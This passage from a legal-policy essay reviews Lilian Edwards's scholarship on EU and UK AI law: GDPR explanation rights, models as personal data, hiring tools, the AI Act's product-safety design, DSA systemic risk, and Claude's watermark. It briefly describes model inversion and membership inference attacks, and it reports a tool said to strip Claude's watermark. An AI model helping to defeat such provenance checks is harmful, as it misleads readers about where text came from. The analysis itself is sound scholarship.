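The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Edwards and Veale had raised this problem in 2017, noting that technologists would see a model's output as something people use to make a decision, not as the decision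 itself.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. The person has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

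The right exists in EU law, and Selbst and Powles were largely correct about where to find it. Wachter and her co-authors were wrong about Article 15, but the Court gave some support to their later proposal when it suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Edwards and Veale's point about coverage is now weaker, at least for scores that lenders rely on heavily.

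The rest of their argument has held up better. Few people would go on as long as the Austrian customer, who won in court, failed to get the decision enforced and had to start again, all over a €10 phone contract. The rejected woman in the hiring example would now have a strong claim to her letter, but it would still contain nothing about the other 1,999 applicants. The AI Act has since added its own right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

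The UK loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that allow significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits where the organisation uses sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them put their side and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no human had any *meaningful* involvement, so an official who just clicks "approve" probably doesn't count. Its safeguards still don't expressly include an explanation of the result. Article 15 remains, and British courts may follow the two EU rulings but don't have to.

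### Whether a trained model can be personal data

Edwards and Veale also looked at rights over the model itself. Companies normally treat a trained model as their own intellectual property, even if they built it from other people's records. With the computer scientist Reuben Binns, Edwards and Veale asked whether it might also be personal data. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) reviewed existing security research on extracting training data, without running new attacks on models, and worked out how European law would apply to the results.

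A hospital might train a model on patients' records, then sell the model but not the records. A buyer who already knows a few facts about some of those patients could use a "model inversion" attack, which combines those facts with the model's outputs to estimate the missing details. Researchers had used this attack to recover patients' genetic markers from a model for choosing doses of a blood-thinning drug. Others had reconstructed faces from a facial recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. A "membership inference" attack reveals only whether someone was in the training data, but that alone is sensitive if everyone in the data has dementia.

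Veale and colleagues compared a model vulnerable to inversion with a file that has had the names removed and the key to them kept elsewhere. The GDPR still treats such a file as personal data. The Court of Justice had also ruled that the information needed to identify someone does not all have to be held by one party. On this view, the hospital's model could be personal data even if the buyer had no other records.

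A company that bought such a model might then have to publish where it came from, which would help people trace where their data goes. A patient could ask for erasure, but removing one person's data usually means retraining the model, which is expensive and would hardly change the patterns it has learned. One reading of the right to object would let any patient veto all use of the model, which the authors thought disproportionate. Selling a model that leaks personal data without a legal basis for the sale could amount to a data breach.

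They advised against building AI regulation on this argument because people's rights would then depend on a model having a security flaw. A well-secured model could harm people just as much and fall outside the rules. They also knew of no attacks exploiting such a flaw outside research.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reached a similar view on the basic question. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, and that regulators must judge this case by case. A 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice partly supports the opposite view. It held that data with the names removed is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, so a buyer with no realistic way to identify the patients may fall outside the law.

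### Automated hiring in the UK

Edwards worked with Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Lina Dencik of Cardiff University to examine three hiring software products used in the UK whose makers claimed to reduce bias. They presented their paper, *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), in Barcelona in January 2020 at the conference now called FAccT, a leading venue for research on fairness in algorithms, where it won an award for best non-technical paper.

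They worked from public material such as patents, company reports, marketing and, in one case, source code. Pymetrics, an American company, has applicants play games based on neuroscience research and compares their results with those of the employer's best performers. HireVue, also American, scores video interviews and games, and removes measures that disadvantage protected groups. Applied, a British company, leaves scoring to people and helps them spot and reduce bias.

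Both American companies tested for bias using US guidance, under which the lowest group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The invented hiring tool above would fail, because it accepts 10% of women and 20% of men. It would pass if it accepted 16% of women, even though 40 fewer women than men would get through out of 1,000 each. British equality law has no such ratio. A practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, so a tool can pass the American test and still be unlawful in Britain.

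Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues concluded that British employers could be importing American ideas of fairness without noticing, in products that might not support the data protection rights of British applicants. They were also concerned that companies define a good candidate by comparison with existing staff, which can repeat old hiring patterns. Unions and regulators would find bias inside a purchased product much harder to spot than bias in a manager. The researchers had no access to the trained models or applicants' data, so they could assess how the companies defined and tested for bias, but not how the tools treated real applicants. Other products on the British market either made no claims about bias or disclosed too little to study.

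## AI as a regulated product and the critique of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates hiring software, which employers usually buy ready-made, in largely the same way as EU law regulates toys and dishwashers. Edwards has criticised this approach since the Act was still a proposal, though in 2010 she helped write a rule stating that robots are products.

### Robots as products

The rule came out of a meeting on robotics that two British research councils held in September 2010. A group drawn from technology, industry, law and the arts wrote five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. The group put them online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published them in *Principles of robotics* with only minor corrections. The group wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot to protect and obey people, as if the robot itself could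 be responsible.

The third principle is that "robots are products", and that designers should use processes that make robots safe and secure. Boden and colleagues pointed to existing standards, safety marks and tests for household appliances and children's toys. They wanted the robotics industry to adopt or develop similar ones, so that makers would take every precaution before selling a robot. In 2022 Edwards wrote that "AI is not a dishwasher" and that the AI Act took an oversimplified view of how AI works.

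The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In 2010 the group contrasted a product with a person, and meant that a human must always answer for what a robot does. In 2022 Edwards contrasted a finished product with a service that many companies build and keep changing. The principles had already allowed for some of this, since designer and user might share the blame when a user's modifications contributed to a fault. Bryson, a co-author, explained in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017) that the group had not written them for every conceivable robot.

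Edwards seems to have changed her mind about testing before sale. The 2010 group expected the methods used for toys to transfer fairly easily to robots. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, pointed out that safety depends on the task, and that it may be hard to identify a robot's exact task within a complex system. Edwards made a similar point in 2022, when she argued that nobody can fully assess a facial recognition system without knowing whether the buyer will use it to control entry to a prison or to track shoppers for advertising.

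### What the AI Act took from product safety law

The AI Act borrowed a 2008 framework from EU product safety law, which puts most duties on the manufacturer before sale. A toy maker, for example, has to meet the legal safety requirements, test the toy, keep a technical file and declare that the toy complies. It then attaches the CE mark and can sell the toy anywhere in the EU. European standards bodies write detailed technical standards, and the law presumes that a maker who follows them has complied. National market surveillance authorities inspect products on sale and can order recalls. This system suits toys because the manufacturer knows the toy best and buyers rarely rebuild it.

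In the AI Act, the provider has the role of the manufacturer. Before selling a high-risk system, it must manage the risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Most providers certify their own compliance. The deployer, such as an employer using hiring software, has fewer duties. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months.

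Almost none of this applies yet. In 2025 Edwards told Solicitors Journal that the high-risk rules would start around August 2026, which was correct at the time. The EU has since postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the rules for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

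### From a researcher to a government department

In *Expert opinion*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Edwards (2022) set out four problems with the proposed Act and a remedy for each. She began with the number of parties involved in an AI system. In her example, a researcher releases a new model-training method online for free. A start-up uses it in a free machine-learning service, and a cloud company builds the resulting model into software that it sells. A government department buys the software for a public service, such as assessing benefit claims.

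Only the department's use is high-risk. The department may have no access to the model or its training data, no engineers who could test the model, and no right under its licence to change it. The suppliers know more, but the first supplier can say it never intended a high-risk use. Edwards wanted providers and deployers to share responsibility according to who had the practical power to fix a problem, as courts had begun to do with organisations that jointly control personal data. As a start, she wanted deployers who put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use to get access to the training or testing data.

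Edwards objected to a draft of the Act from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The draft made the deployer, rather than the company that made the system, responsible for high-risk uses of general-purpose AI. She thought this would excuse Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had the data, the money and control of the models.

The adopted Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Their makers must give technical documentation to companies that build on them, and makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act also replaces the proposal's confusing term "user" with "deployer", as Edwards and others had suggested. This does not show that Edwards caused either change. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ada in Europe* says the institute first called for rules on such models in early 2022, but does not claim that this call led to the chapter.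 The release of ChatGPT that November probably had more influence on the chapter than the institute's call.

The department's position is still uncertain. If the cloud company sells its software for assessing benefits, the company is the provider and has the provider's duties. If it sells general software that the department adapts to assess benefits, the department becomes the provider. The 2026 version of Article 25 then requires the cloud company to hand over documentation, disclose known faults and give the department access for testing, with fines if it refuses. But the company has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

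A cautious lawyer would put that sentence in every contract. A department that ignored it would take on all the duties that Edwards thought a deployer could not carry out alone. A separate rule requires providers of high-risk systems to make written agreements with their suppliers. This may help, but a company that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign one. The rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, which would usually include the researcher. This seems fair, since the researcher earns nothing from the method and may never learn who uses it.

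### Complaints from affected people

If the department's software wrongly marked someone's benefit claim as fraudulent, the proposed Act would have given the claimant no rights. Edwards thought this indefensible in a law meant to protect fundamental rights, particularly because complaints from individuals and campaigners had been crucial to enforcing the GDPR. She wanted providers to consult affected people before certifying a system, perhaps through a standing panel similar to a jury. She also wanted representatives of affected people to have a say in the industry-dominated bodies that write technical standards.

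People could complain about any AI system after its release, not only about high-risk ones. An EU ombudsman would group the complaints, look for patterns and pass the most serious to a regulator or court. Organisations could also sue on people's behalf.

The adopted Act contains part of this. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the claimant a remedy. Article 86 lets the claimant ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the part the AI system played in it. This right covers decisions in which an official relied on the software's output, so it avoids the GDPR's restriction to "solely" automated decisions. A commentator for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right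 to an explanation. Even then, the claimant has to challenge the decision elsewhere, so Edwards and Veale's warning about the transparency fallacy still applies.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It applied from 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone it with the high-risk rules, because it is in a different chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

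The Act has no ombudsman and no standing panel. It extended an EU directive on collective lawsuits to breaches of the Act, but that directive lets organisations sue traders on behalf of consumers, and someone claiming benefits from a government department is probably not a consumer.

### Fixed lists or reviewable criteria

The Act sorts AI systems using lists of banned uses, high-risk uses and uses that must be labelled. Edwards regarded the lists as political compromises that nobody could test against stated criteria. For example, the Council's draft added insurance to the high-risk list but not emotion recognition, which many people considered unscientific. It is hard to argue for adding a system to the list when nobody can explain why the existing ones are there.

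Her remedy was to use the criteria already in the proposal for adding new systems later. These include how many people a system may harm, how far those people depend on it and whether they can reverse the result. A court or regulator could then check whether a company had classified its system correctly.

The Commission replied that fixed lists create certainty. A company that sells hiring software only has to check whether hiring is on the list, not judge how dangerous its product is. Edwards accepted that companies might cheat or be too optimistic if they assessed themselves, so she proposed having an outside auditor check the assessment. She admitted that this would add cost and delay, but thought it worthwhile because people would be more willing to use AI they could trust.

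For hiring software the Commission has the better argument, since the company can find out in a few minutes whether its system counts as high-risk. But the adopted Act removes some of that certainty. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system can decide that the system poses no significant risk and so avoid most of the duties. It must document and register this decision, but no outsider has to approve it. The Act therefore includes the self-assessment that the Commission had warned against, without the outside audit that Edwards wanted. A market surveillance authority can re-examine the decision later only if it has a reason to doubt it. A provider that misclassified its system to get round the rules faces a fine.

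The EU has changed the lists since the proposal. The adopted Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools and treats other uses of it as high-risk. In 2026 the EU added a ban, effective 2 December, on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The lists can therefore be updated to cover new dangers, but this update required a new law, which was passed after "nudification" apps had already spread.

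### Assessing effects on fundamental rights

The proposal referred to fundamental rights 80 times but did not require a general assessment of how an AI system would affect them. Providers of high-risk systems had to certify that they met certain requirements, hardly any of which concerned rights. Edwards wanted every system the Act covered to undergo an impact assessment before release. The assessment would cover harm to groups and the environment and whether anyone needed the system at all, and it would take account of the views of people the system might affect. The company would have to publish it.

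She recommended this "with some hesitancy". Assessing every system would be expensive, especially because the Act covered ordinary rule-based software as well as machine learning. Her own divorce-law program from the expert-system years might have counted as AI. She suggested that the EU could reduce the burden by narrowing the Act's scope, though some campaigners feared this would leave harmful software unregulated.

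Article 27 of the adopted Act requires a much narrower assessment. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, who it may harm and what they will do if something goes wrong, but they don't have to consult the people affected. They must send the result to the market surveillance authority, and public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database.

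The benefits department would therefore have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. A private employer generally would not, even if its hiring tool accepted men at twice the rate of women. It would still need a GDPR impact assessment, but it could keep that private. Since July 2026 organisations have been able to reuse parts of their GDPR assessment for Article 27, and the EU's AI Office is to provide a questionnaire. Edwards had also wanted to avoid duplication, but a questionnaire may encourage people to fill in boxes without much investigation.

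### Systemic risk in the DSA and the AI Act

Most search engines, social media feeds and targeted advertising fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The DSA covers the largest of these services, and both laws require some companies to assess "systemic risk". The term comes from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue that the DSA identifies such risks better than the more recent AI Act. They presented the paper at FAccT in Montreal in June 2026.

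The DSA applies its risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. In the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the products other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

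Suppose a large search engine adds AI summaries, and they invent accusations against thousands of people, including the plumber from the earlier example. The DSA requires the search engine to consider this risk to fundamental rights. The company that made the model may have no matching duty, because older models also invent things, usually more often. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found a rate of such errors of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the newer GPT-4. A newer model might still do more harm because it is more convincing, but this would be hard to prove.

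They make a similar criticism of the code of practice that the Commission published for model makers in July 2025. The code lists four specific systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only among the further matters companies have to consider.

The DSA doesn't define systemic risk, and critics say its open-ended list of such risks leaves too much to politics and negotiation with the platforms. It also doesn't cover chatbots that aren't part of a large platform or search engine. A computing threshold is flawed but easy to check. Hacker and colleagues accept that the EU may want to limit the heaviest duties to certain models, for instance to spare small companies, but they want the AI Act to separate that choice from the definition of systemic risk.

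Their own test is based on how large the harm is, whether it damages society as well as individuals, whether anyone can undo it and how unpredictably it may spread. They apply it to large-scale discrimination, false information and environmental damage, and find all three systemic. The test describes serious harm sensibly, but a regulator with a small staff would still have to decide which of the three to pursue first.

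The 2026 amendment makes the DSA assessment the starting point for AI inside very large platforms, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues had warned that starting with the DSA assessment would work only if companies assessed the model and the platform together. Their example was Grok, the chatbot on X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a platform that could spread them immediately.

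### Enforcement and the UK's choice

Both laws depend on regulators being willing to enforce them. In the 2025 interview with Solicitors Journal, Edwards said that Ireland, the main GDPR regulator for most large American technology companies in Europe, had been timid. She thought the UK was no better, because governments wanted investment and went easy on companies to get it. The 2026 amendment avoids relying on one country's regulator for some AI systems. It gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large platforms. The office will still need enough staff and political support to regulate the largest companies.

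Edwards was frustrated when the UK decided not to follow the AI Act. She argued that Britain mostly uses AI that other countries develop, and that any British company selling AI into the EU has to comply with the Act anyway. She also rejected the idea that regulation prevents innovation, arguing that nobody would buy cars if they regularly burst into flames. Large companies often prefer common rules, and a senior Google lawyer had told her the company cared less about what Europe's rules were than about having the same rules everywhere.

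By 2025 she was less certain. The Trump administration and American technology companies were pushing back against EU regulation, which she called the "Mar-a-Lago effect", and she thought Britain might benefit by offering the companies a friendlier home. She attributed this to luck rather than government strategy.

Edwards's argument for alignment is strongest for companies that export AI and weaker for the many British organisations that only use it. She mentioned a friend at a Glasgow property law firm who was excited about checking land titles with ChatGPT, and said she had warned the friend to supervise it properly. Checking land titles isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so even if the UK had copied the Act, the firm would have had to do little more than train its staff.

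### The watermark in Claude's text

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect where they came from. The duty began in August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anthropic announced that it would put a watermark in text from its model Claude, and some users objected. Edwards defended the company in a 2026 blog post for CREATe, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*.

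Companies can attach a signed file to an image to record where it came from. This works badly for text, because the record is lost as soon as someone copies the words into an email. Anthropic instead changes how Claude chooses words. A language model often has several suitable options for the next word and picks among them partly at random. The watermark replaces some of that randomness with a hidden pattern that a detector can find but a reader won't notice.

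The detector cannot measure how much of the work Claude did. A novelist who asked Claude to tidy a chapter she had written might get the same mark as someone who generated the whole chapter. Critics said that marking the edited chapter went beyond the Act, which exempts AI that only helps with standard editing. Edwards replied that the Act neither requires nor forbids a mark in such cases. Anthropic had openly said that its mark was not conclusive, and she thought that any unfair conclusions people drew from it were mainly a problem of social norms.

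She is probably right about the law, but this lets Anthropic off rather lightly. In 2022 she argued that companies at the start of the chain should share responsibility for what happens further down it, and a novelist's readers are unlikely to look up the company's explanation. Edwards also doubted the value of labelling duties because she expected ordinary people to accept automatic labels, dishonest people to evade them and others to find services without them. A developer had already released a tool that he said could remove Claude's watermark. A student who wanted to hide AI use could try it, while the novelist might not know her chapter was marked.
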